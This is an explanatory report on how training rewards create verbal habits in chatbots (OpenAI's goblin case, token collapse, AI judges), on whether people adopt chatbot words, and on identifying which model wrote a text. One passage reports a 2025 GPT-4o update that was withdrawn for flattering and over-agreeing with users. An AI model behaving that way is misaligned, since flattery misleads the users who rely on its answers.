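Later training does not always narrow a model's choices, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be less varied or more varied than the people they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both errors.

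The same reward can also produce very different habits in two models if their starting probabilities differ. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a model that initially gives one of two answers 99% of the time. With the KL penalty weight β set to 1, training multiplies the starting probabilities by the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers the rarer answer 60% of the time, the trained model still gives the common one 98.5% of the time. An answer whose starting probability is zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

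### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case of a reward producing a verbal habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

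Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities. Its hidden instructions told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so on average they used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

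The instructions could account for some of that difference, since they asked for playful language. OpenAI suspected that training was adding to it, because mentions of the creatures had become more common from one model to the next. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that contained either word.

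Developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But OpenAI found that the creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions as in answers written with them. The company concluded that the habit had spread from one kind of answer to the other.

It also describes a loop that could make the habit permanent. The reward makes the word more common in the model's answers, developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the word by imitation. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

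OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, which appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

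### How strong is the evidence about the goblins?

OpenAI could examine the reward itself, which no outside researcher has been able to do for "delve". The audit compared answers to the same problem, so a difference in subject can't explain why the answers that mentioned goblins scored higher.

The audit can't show that the word itself raised the reward. An answer containing "goblin" was probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. This makes little difference to the result, because training raises the probability of the whole answer, including "goblin", whether or not the word affected the score. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, and OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were, though the formula shows that the size of the gap matters a great deal.

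A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI reports no such experiment. Mentions of goblins fell after it retired the personality, which shows that the personality's instructions had increased them. This fall is not evidence about the reward, since the model's training had not changed. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, a fall in later models could not show which change caused it.

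OpenAI, which built the reward, also does not explain why creature words scored well. Many other words are playful, and the published part of the instructions does not mention goblins or gremlins. Liberman's question about why ChatGPT would choose "delve" over "probe" applies here too. OpenAI does not show that the first rise, in GPT-5.1, had the same cause. It says only that the habit may have begun earlier.

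OpenAI's checks missed another habit besides the goblins. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of research on such habits, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) write that the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too ready to agree with and praise its users. The standard evaluations and preference signals had not detected the change.

### Why a rewarded style spreads

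The spread of the goblins fits the results of smaller experiments. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 rounds of reinforcement learning on two models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models were given short factual questions and earned 1 point if the grader accepted their answer, 0 if it did not, and half a point for saying "I don't know". The grader was an answer key, another model, or a program in which the researchers had planted errors.

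When a grader wrongly rewarded a particular answer, the model memorised it for that question, but little carried over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions too, in all eight runs. Yue and Vance attribute this to the fact that an answer's form, unlike its correctness, doesn't depend on the question. A word like "goblin" is closer to form, because it can turn up in a metaphor about anything.

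A few rewards may be enough to create a verbal habit. Yue and Vance trained Llama on 750 questions, including twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that it had answered correctly. They changed only the grader's verdicts on those twelve. When the grader accepted all twelve answers, the trained model said "I don't know" to 5% of questions about other former states whose capitals it had known. When the grader rejected all twelve, it said so to 90%. In related runs with strict judges, the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", and the model gave the right capital about 95% of the time. It had kept almost all of its knowledge but had learned to say "I don't know" when asked about the capitals of former states.

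Creature words rose by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, which may also be a clue to the mechanism. Suppose "goblin" appears in one in 100 answers with the instructions and one in 10,000 without them. If training raises the word's score by the same amount everywhere, it multiplies both figures by about the same factor. Doubling them gives two in 100 and two in 10,000. Users of the ordinary setting would hardly notice the change. OpenAI does not say whether this happened in its model.

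### When one token takes over

Li and colleagues found a shift of this general kind in models trained on preferences. Their October 2026 paper deals with an extreme failure in which a model ends up repeating a single token.

Training on preferences rewards a model for the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. If both scores fall by the same amount, that difference doesn't change, so the fall has little effect on training. Li and colleagues found that the models' internal state drifted in a direction that lowers both scores equally. The drift was nearly the same for every prompt, at every position in the text, and for both chosen and rejected answers. Since a model computes the probability of the next token from this internal state, a constant shift can raise the probability of the same token everywhere.

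In their main example, they trained Llama 2 to rank descriptions of driving decisions. On 600 lists it had not seen, it put the best option first 99.5% of the time. But when asked to write, it repeated "textt", a meaningless fragment that the original model had ranked far down its vocabulary. With this training method, 14 of 17 base models collapsed within the training budgets tested. Twelve settled on a single token, and two cycled through the forms of one word, "collision" or "crash".

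Further tests show that the shift caused the collapse. Adding it to an untrained Llama 2 made the same fragment dominate on every test prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half its effect from the collapsed model reduced the share of broken answers from 100% to zero.

Ordinary chatbots don't behave like this. According to the paper, the method that caused the collapse keeps pushing the chosen and rejected answers apart long after the model can distinguish them, whereas standard DPO, with β = 0.1, stops much sooner. DPO did not cause a collapse even with three times the usual training. It still produced the shift, but the shift was smaller and did not point strongly at any one token.

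Li and colleagues found that preference training promoted "textt", which no judge had preferred, as a side effect of a loss that measures only differences. A verbal habit in a finished chatbot is therefore not proof that a rater preferred the word or that a reward model scored it highly. However, Li and colleagues did not study words such as "delve", and a mild version of this shift may have nothing to do with such words.

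### Another company's model as the judge

The judge need not belong to the company that trains the chatbot. Suppose company B has its own model write two answers to each prompt, has company A's chatbot pick the better one, and trains on those choices. None of A's sentences enter B's training data. But if A's chatbot picks an answer containing "nuanced" over an otherwise equal one 54% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds that B's model uses the word by about five.

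Developers often use AI judges, as they did for UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's preference data. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes researchers and companies using OpenAI's models to generate, rate and rewrite samples, often to build competing models. It argues that this is why even models without preference training of their own imitate ChatGPT's style. Only the rating influences a model through a reward signal, since generating and rewriting put ChatGPT's own words into the data.

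This would spread A's characteristic words in particular only if A's chatbot preferred writing like its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a similar bias, in which AI judges unfairly favored models trained on data that the judge had generated. The bias was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. It could come from vocabulary or from other features that the judge and the trained model share.

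Many models share some of the same tastes as judges, so the styles of different companies' models would converge whichever judge each company used. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people, GPT-4 and open reward models all favour certain formats, such as bold text and lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested judges from three companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and found that, on average, they chose vague and flattering answers more often than people did. Judges also often make the same mistakes. In Yue and Vance's experiments with judges from four laboratories, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

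A judge can only choose among the answers it sees, so if B's model writes all of them, the judge can make a word more common but can't introduce one that B's model never uses. The judge's influence would be a hard way to explain a distinctive phrase that appears in A's chatbot and then suddenly in B's. Public preference data make that influence harder to isolate, because the answers often come from other companies' models. A developer that runs DPO on such data trains its model directly on those answers as well as on the judge's verdicts.

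A judge also passes on very little knowledge. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge of the answers corrected about one answer in 100 on new questions. A judge can affect style much more. When they trained Llama with a judge built on OLMo, Llama's answers to one set of questions became full sentences and doubled in length. They measured length but did not count particular words. A direct test of the judge's effect on vocabulary would keep B's answers the same, change only the judge, and count "nuanced" before and after training.

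## Are people picking up chatbot words themselves?

People are probably picking up chatbot words themselves, but much less than the surge in scientific abstracts suggests. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, while "delves" reached 28 times its expected level in biomedical abstracts. "Delve" has since become rarer in podcasts than it probably would have been without ChatGPT.

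The word "delves" can get into an abstract in three ways. ChatGPT may have written the whole text. The scientist may have written "examines" and asked ChatGPT to polish the draft. Or the scientist may have typed "delves" unaided, after seeing the word in many chatbot answers. Counting words in published abstracts cannot distinguish these cases, and only the last is a change in people's own vocabulary.

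Unscripted speech helps to show whether people are picking up chatbot words or pasting chatbot text. Speakers in a live conversation have to find each word themselves, so a rise in "delve" would suggest that the word had entered their vocabulary. This doesn't work if the speech is scripted, and a lecturer may be reading notes that ChatGPT wrote.

### Listening to 737,083 hours of podcasts

Hiromu Yakura noticed that he was saying "delve" more often and worked with colleagues to test whether people were picking up words from chatbots. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) first examined academic talks and later podcasts. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes.

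The researchers began with 1,407,131 English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026 and screened out scripted speech in two steps. They first used software to check ten minutes from the middle of each episode, and kept the episode only if at least two people spoke and took turns at least four times. This removed monologues but not scripted dialogues, so they trained a second program to judge from the sound whether people were speaking spontaneously. Listeners supplied the training examples by rating clips from 1 (clearly scripted) to 4 (clearly spontaneous), using signs such as hesitations, filler words and self-corrections. The program was about 90% accurate on ratings not used in training, and the researchers kept episodes that scored above 3.

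They also transcribed every episode with the same software. YouTube's own transcripts showed a sudden rise in "um" from about May 2020, which probably came from a change in YouTube's software.

To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. They measured the share of episodes each month that contained "delve" and selected the 100 words whose shares had moved most like it over the previous six years. They excluded words with similar meanings, which ChatGPT might have displaced, and words that ChatGPT overuses or underuses. A program chose the weights that best reproduced the trend for "delve" before December 2022, and usually only a handful of words received any weight. The same weighted average after that date gives the expected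 level.

The table shows how far "delve" was above or below that level.

| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | Six months to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The 44% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. As a check, the researchers treated each of the 100 comparison words as if it were the one ChatGPT had affected. None departed from its own synthetic control as sharply as "delve" did, which gives *p* = 1/101, or about 0.01. In sports podcasts, use of "delve" fell by 7%.

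The rise is therefore clearest where speakers were most likely to use ChatGPT or read its prose. In the sample from all categories, the early rise was weak. The evidence for the later fall is stronger, though its confidence interval is wide, from −57% to −7%.

The researchers then repeated the analysis for 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in scientific abstracts after OpenAI's models had revised them. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common in speech relative to their synthetic controls, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels. "Underscore" fell, although ChatGPT uses it especially often.

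On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7% a year faster than before, relative to their controls. That is fast for ordinary vocabulary, though few listeners would notice it. The paper also reports that the median word peaked at about 50% above its expected level, but that figure uses each word's highest point.

### A smaller study with a similar result

Tom Juzek's group at Florida State University reached a similar conclusion from a much smaller sample of speech. For *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), they collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology. For each podcast, they took the same number of episodes from before and after 2022 and listened to a sample episode to check that people were talking freely.

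Of the 34 chatbot words they looked for, 20 occurred in the recordings. Fourteen became more common, five of them significantly, and six became rarer, including "realm" and "crucial". Together, use of the words rose by about 23%, while use of a comparison set of their synonyms rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

"Delve" rose by 47%, close to the estimate of Yakura and colleagues, but the change, from roughly 32 uses to 50, was not statistically significant. "Surpass" more than doubled on similarly small numbers, from about 16 uses to 41.

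Two details weaken the overall result. Use of "align" rose significantly, but Anderson and colleagues point out that people now talk a lot about aligning AI with human values. The study also matched the number of episodes, but not their length. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, so some of the change may reflect how people talk on that show.

### Scripts, older trends and younger speakers

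Neither study can completely exclude read-out text. The screening program that Yakura and colleagues trained judged only about twelve minutes from the middle of each episode, but an episode is counted if "delve" occurs anywhere in it. An episode in which the host reads out an introduction written by ChatGPT ("today we delve into...") and then chats freely for an hour would pass the screen and be counted. Anderson and colleagues found scripted advertisements hard to remove for the same reason.

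If scripted passages in one episode in ten caused the entire 44% rise, "delve" would have to appear in 5.4 times as many of those episodes as before. That increase would be large, but smaller than the one in scientific abstracts. Counting only words from the part of each episode that the program evaluated would largely settle whether scripted passages explain the rise.

Trends that began before 2022 are a weaker objection to the podcast result. Many chatbot words were already becoming more common, and a simple before-and-after comparison, like the one by Anderson and colleagues, attributes that growth to the later period. Juzek studied news archives going back to 2012 in ten languages and found that some words rose slowly before 2022 and much faster afterwards, but journalists may have used chatbots to write the later articles.

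The synthetic control accounts for a steady trend by matching six years of earlier use. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the test as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months. For those dates, the growth of the 36 favoured words changed very little on average. The change appeared only from the real release date onwards and was largest for a start in September 2023, which is consistent with people needing time to pick up the words. ChatGPT may still have sped up a change that had already begun, as Anderson and colleagues think possible.

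Age is harder to rule out as a cause because neither podcast study compares older and younger speakers. If young people already favoured these words, their growing share of podcast guests would raise the count without any influence from ChatGPT. This shift would be gradual, though, so it should not produce a sharp change within months of ChatGPT's launch. It explains the later fall of "delve" even less well. Age could still account for part of the rise in words whose use has stayed high, such as "meticulous".

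Comparing age groups at a single date might not settle this either. Linguists have long used that method, which assumes that adults' language is mostly fixed, but a study described in PsyPost's *Researchers fed 7.9 million speeches into AI* found that speakers of all ages take part in changes as they happen. Following the same people over several years, with records of how much they used chatbots, would be more informative. Anderson and colleagues think a firm causal claim requires such a study, but that it would be extremely difficult to carry out.

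### Can one conversation change a person's words?

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly assigning the words people hear. Yakura and colleagues published their plan in advance and analysed data from 496 participants, who played a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant picked it out and then described it aloud. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the chatbot used only one word, chosen at random.

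During the game, people used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. They then did three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles. When they next described new pictures for an imagined human player, with no chatbot present, the figures were 58% and 23%. Asked at the end which of the two words they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

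The experiment shows that a chatbot can change someone's choice of words without their noticing. It does not show that the change lasts beyond the session, or that people adopt a bookish word like "delve" in the same way as "mug", which they all used already. The new pictures were also part of the same game, so participants may have kept using the chatbot's terms as the game's vocabulary. This objection applies less to the final question about preference, where the effect was much smaller, at 13 percentage points above chance.

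People also adopt words from one another in conversation, and chatbots may be no more influential than people in this way. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), language learners talked to a person and to an AI. The AI used more than twice as many words that were new to the conversation, and learners took up 9.3% of them, compared with 16.2% of the new words their human partner used. The difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for how much each side said. Unlike any one person, however, a chatbot has the same verbal habits in conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

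### Why web pages can't answer the question

Written text can show how far chatbot words have spread, but not whether a person or a chatbot chose them. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center from archives made between January 2021 and July 2026. In pages published after ChatGPT's release, the rate of 27 words and phrases typical of chatbots rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 26.0 in the first half of 2026. The "it's not just X, it's Y" construction rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

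More than half of the rise in the use of this vocabulary came by the second half of 2023, when the rate was already 21.4. The starting figure is the least reliable, because Pew Research Center could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages, and few of the pages archived in early 2023 can have been published after ChatGPT's release. Measured from the second half of 2023, the increase is about 21%.

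Chatbots alone could have produced the whole rise. In the July 2026 sample, Pew's detection software found signs of AI writing or editing in 35% of the dated pages from after ChatGPT's release. Suppose people wrote the other 65% of the text and still used the 27 terms 11.9 times per 10,000 words. The average would reach 26 if the terms appeared about 52 times per 10,000 words in the chatbot pages, a little over four times the human rate. For many chatbot words, the ratio of chatbot to human use is well above that.

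Counting the words only in pages that the software classed as human would undercount people who have adopted them. The software looks for chatbot-like wording, so it is more likely to class these people's writing as machine-written.

### Writers who avoid the words

The rate of chatbot vocabulary in Pew's sample has slipped since the second half of 2025, when it was 28.2. Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026) quotes Bestvater suggesting that people may be changing their writing to set it apart from a chatbot's, though the evidence Bestvater mentions is anecdotal. The rate would also fall if newer models used the words less.

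Researchers disagree about which cause matters more. Geng and Trotta attributed the fall of "delve" in arXiv abstracts to writers who removed it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, attributes a similar fall to changes in the models. Of 17 well-known chatbot words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024 compared with 2021 and 2022, and seven of those had dropped below their earlier level by 2026. The paper argues that writers were not avoiding the words, because only some of them fell. Geng and Trotta found a similar split but took it as a sign that writers avoid only the notorious words.

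Speech is a better test because a new model can't edit a conversation. If people had only stopped hearing "delve" from chatbots, its use should have returned towards the expected level. In podcasts it fell well below that level, which suggests that speakers were avoiding it. But Yakura and colleagues report that GPT-5 makes "delve" slightly rarer when it revises scientific abstracts, so people who imitated the newer model might also say it a little less.

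Some people may be moving towards chatbot style while others move away. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, compared messages that 2,100 people posted on the chat platform Discord before and after ChatGPT's release. They measured how much easier each text was for a recent language model to predict than for one trained only on text from before 2022. By this measure, 18% of these people moved towards recent text and 21% kept or increased their distance from it. The average score rose in early 2023 and partly reversed from late that year. However, new topics and slang would also make a text easier for the recent model to predict, and some of the 18% may have been pasting in chatbot text.

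*Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis (Mezeklieva, 2026), tested deliberate avoidance of chatbot language by having people edit a news article to make it sound more human. Each person edited the previous person's version, trying to stay ahead of a simulated chatbot that had learned from the earlier edits. Participants found changes to make in every round, but the variety of words in the articles declined steadily. They simplified the text rather than inventing a vocabulary of their own.

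Adoption is harder to measure because some people avoid chatbot words. If half of a podcast's guests say "delve" more often and the other half stop saying it, the total may hardly change, even though ChatGPT has affected all of them. The 44% is therefore a net figure, and more people may have picked up the word than it suggests.

### From people back into models

If people have adopted these words from chatbots, a new model could learn them from text that people wrote unaided after 2022, even if its developer used no chatbot output. Anderson and colleagues describe this loop, and Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent source of training data. Neither group measured the effect on a trained model, and no study appears to have done so.

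A rough calculation suggests that human adoption has only a small effect on how often "delve" appears in training text. Suppose people use "delves" 0.32 times per million words, as in PubMed abstracts from before the surge, and adoption raises this by 44%, as in the podcasts. That adds 0.14 occurrences per million words. ChatGPT-3.5 used the word 183 times per million words in its abstracts, so chatbot text would produce the same increase if it made up less than 0.1% of the training text. A developer would have to filter out nearly all chatbot text before human adoption became the main source of the increase.

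When chatbots overuse a word only mildly, people picking it up could raise its frequency more than chatbot text does. If chatbots use a word twice as often as people, a collection with 1% chatbot text contains it just 1% more often. Even the 7% yearly gain found in podcasts would be a larger increase. Many ordinary words on the longer lists of chatbot vocabulary may be only mildly overused, though nobody has shown that people adopt such words at that rate.

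Human text can't by itself explain a model's extreme overuse of a word. A 44% rise in people's use of the word would give a base model a rise of about 44%, and any further increase would have to come from post-training. If people avoid "delve", a future model could use it less often without any decision by its developer.

These effects would reach every company that trains on recent human text, so two companies' models could become slightly more alike in vocabulary even if neither company had used any chatbot's answers. A model whose training data end before December 2022 could not have picked up a word from ChatGPT's users in this way.

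## Can word use show which model wrote a text?

Word use can often show which model wrote a text if the candidates are a few known chatbots and the investigator has many sample texts from each. Under those conditions, the best programs identify the right chatbot more than 90% of the time, and simpler programs that use only word frequencies do so more than 80% of the time. These programs do much worse on short or heavily edited texts, closely related models, and versions released after the samples were collected.

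Researchers usually treat text attribution as a classification task. They choose a fixed list of candidate models, give every model the same prompts, and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They train a program called a classifier on most of the answers, then test whether it can identify which model wrote each of the rest. The prompts have to match because otherwise the classifier could identify a model by topic alone, for example if most of that model's samples were about cooking.

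### Telling five chatbots apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model around the end of 2024, trained the classifier on 10,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. The classifier was a language model adapted to return one of the five names. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

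To find out which clues mattered, the researchers removed some and trained the classifier again. Without punctuation and formatting, it was right 95.1% of the time. When they also shuffled the words of each answer into random order, it was still right 88.9% of the time, so word choice alone carries most of the information. Shuffling the letters reduced accuracy to 39.1%. Layout also carries information, since accuracy was 73.1% when the researchers kept only headings, lists and other formatting and replaced the text with "xxx".

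Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers. The classifier's accuracy was 91.4% after rewording, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. They conclude that meaning matters more than the exact choice of words, but that doesn't quite follow, because a translation preserves many word choices. For example, an answer that opens with "Certainly!" will probably open with a Chinese equivalent. The researchers had also trained the classifier on answers rewritten in the same way, and such training would help an investigator only if they knew how someone had disguised the text.

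### How this differs from spotting "delve"

A reader who suspects ChatGPT because of "delve" is relying on a single word that most texts don't contain. Juzek and Ward found "delves" 183 times per million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts, and even at that rate it would appear in fewer than 4% of 200-word abstracts. When it does appear, it may help to distinguish a chatbot from a person, but it is weak evidence of which chatbot wrote the text, since several may overuse it.

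A classifier can use words that appear in almost every text. In a simpler version of their test, Sun and colleagues counted every word and every pair of neighbouring words, and gave less importance to those found in most answers. The classifier then learned a weight for each word and each model, and gave each candidate model *k* a score:

*s*ₖ = *b*ₖ + the sum over all words of (*w* × *x*)

Here *x* is the word's adjusted count in the text, *w* is its weight for model *k*, and *b*ₖ is a constant. The classifier outputs the model with the highest score. This method was right 85.5% of the time.

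The largest weights identify each model's typical phrases. ChatGPT's included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", while Claude's included "here", "according to" and "based on". Among smaller open models, Gemma's included "let me" and "know if", presumably from offers such as "let me know if you have questions". These phrases come from 2024 models, and such lists soon go out of date.

Few of these phrases would make a reader suspicious. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four chatbots. Readers wouldn't notice that, but a 200-word text contains about a dozen uses of "the", so its frequency provides a little evidence even in a short text. The opening is especially informative, and the classifier identified the correct model about half the time from the first token alone.

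A classifier's accuracy depends on the number of training samples. With only ten, a classifier for four open chatbots was right 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy levelled off at around 10,000 samples.

Post-training seems to make models easier to tell apart. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time for those four chatbots and 87.3% for their base models, whose typical phrases were mostly common words such as "the" and "you". But the two groups responded to different prompts, which could account for part of the gap.

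### Eight families, with the obvious clues removed

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered 799 prompts, most of them open-ended, and a classifier learned to identify the model from about 640 answers per model at a time. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

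The researchers trained separate classifiers on four groups of clues:

- Layout and length covers 25 measurements, such as the number of paragraphs, headings and commas.
- Style statistics include the variety of the vocabulary, the share of pronouns, and sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun.
- Words covers single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of three to five characters.
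- Meaning is a list of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model produces to represent what a text is about.

They then made the task harder by cutting 15 words from each end of any answer longer than 50 words and removing all formatting, capital letters and punctuation. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini reworded the whole answer first. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

| Clues | Original answers | Surface clues removed | Reworded, surface clues removed |
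|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and length | 52.42% | 25.59% | 23.08% |
| Style statistics | 60.72% | 49.62% | 41.79% |
| Words | 80.07% | 67.76% | 53.94% |
| Meaning | 66.04% | 50.94% | 41.90% |
| All four | 81.41% | 67.04% | 55.87% |

Words were the best single group of clues in every column, and adding the other three groups hardly helped. The 67.76% is a better measure of vocabulary than the 80.07%, because the runs of characters used for the 80.07% can include punctuation and formatting marks. Even the 67.76% is more than five times the rate for guessing.

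These figures are lower than the 97.1% from the earlier test, but Modarres and colleagues had more candidate models, about a sixteenth as many training texts per model, and a simpler classifier, so the drop does not show that chatbots have become more alike. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained Sun and colleagues' classifier on about 30,000 texts from each of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It identified the correct model 99.56% of the time, even though the texts were plain prose of about 90 to 220 words.

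### Close relatives

Models from the same family are much harder to separate. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8% of the time on four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Modarres and colleagues tested pairs of Llama models, and their word-based classifier was right 59% of the time for the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, and 60% for the large versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3.

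Although these percentages are similar, 59.8% is more than double the 25% expected from guessing among four models, while 60% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two.

Some related models are easy to tell apart. With two versions of Mistral Small, words alone were enough to identify the correct version 94% of the time. The figure was 79% for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, and 68% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and a later update.

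Weak evidence can become strong when an investigator has many texts by the same writer. If a classifier is right 60% of the time on each text and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 texts will be right about 98% of the time. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) takes a related approach, testing whether most of the texts in a set come from a particular model. The errors may not be independent, since a classifier that misjudges one legal document may misjudge others for the same reason. This approach also requires many texts, so a teacher with one suspicious essay can't use it.

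### Short texts and rewritten texts

To measure the effect of length, Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on parts of reworded answers that were at least 400 words long, with formatting and punctuation removed. It was right about 22% of the time with 50 words from the beginning or middle, about 27% with 50 words from the end, and about half the time with the whole answer. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of methods for identifying authors, also reports that attribution gets worse on short texts and on texts that mix human and machine writing.

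A short text is less of a problem if nobody has altered it, as the 99.56% result on passages of around 200 words shows. In Sun and colleagues' tests, accuracy improved little beyond 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words of English.

The task given to the chatbot can matter more than length. Modarres and colleagues used all four groups of clues to train a classifier on three sets of prompts, then tested it on a fourth set. It was right for 95% of answers that gave advice or argued a case, 88% of stories and 85% of explanations, but only 39% of texts that combined supplied notes and 36% of those that rewrote a supplied passage. Using words alone, it was right for 28% of the rewrites. When a chatbot combines notes or rewrites a passage, much of the vocabulary comes from the source.

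In scientific writing, word use is seriously limited as evidence of which model was used, because many authors write their own draft and ask a chatbot to polish it. The word "delves" might suggest that a chatbot had worked on an abstract, but most of the other words would be the scientist's own and would give little indication of which chatbot it was.

An investigator who knows the prompt could give it to every candidate model and look at how the disputed text differs from the average of their answers, which removes much of the prompt's effect. This method raised accuracy on the rewrites to 49%. But someone who finds a text online rarely knows the prompt, and would also need the original draft.

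### When the model changes

Developers replace their models every few months, so an investigator's samples can soon be out of date. Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on one version from each of five model families and tested them on three later versions from each. The score of the classifier from Sun and colleagues fell from 99.56% to 71.98%.

Changing the kind of text lowered the classifier's accuracy much less. When the same models wrote patent abstracts and forum questions instead of news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and reviews, the classifier was still right 95.04% of the time. When both the models and the kind of text changed, it was right 65.27% of the time.

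For the new kinds of text, the models were also told to write as a patent specialist or a member of an online forum. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that each chatbot has its own default style but can write quite differently when told to play a character. The small loss in this test suggests that a simple role does little to hide which model wrote a text, though an elaborate one might do more.

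Ko and colleagues also built a method, ATLAS, to handle new model versions better. It trains a separate imitation of each model family's writing and compares the probabilities that these imitations give to every token in the disputed text. The usual way to combine such comparisons is to multiply them, which lets one unusual word dominate the result. If "delve" is 200 times as probable under the imitation of family A as under that of family B, it would take about 56 other words, each 10% more probable under B, to cancel it. ATLAS limits how much any one token can count, so about 18 such words would be enough.

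In a test with 10,000 training texts per family, this limit raised accuracy on later model versions from 78.24% to 82.79%, but changed it by less than a percentage point when the training and test texts came from the same versions. A few conspicuous words are therefore most misleading when a model has changed since the samples were collected. With all the training texts, ATLAS was right 84.30% of the time on later versions.

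Its errors were also lopsided. It labelled 32.5% of texts by newer Gemini models and 13.7% of those by newer GPT models as Claude's. Since every family supplied the same number of texts, at least three in ten of its "Claude" labels were wrong. The overall accuracy of 84% therefore overstates how reliable those labels were.

A model can also change without a new name. Wu and colleagues record that the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model under the same name on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing it. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes six days that month on which Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data. The model's comments were also about 16% longer on those days, which suggests that users were getting a different model or configuration.

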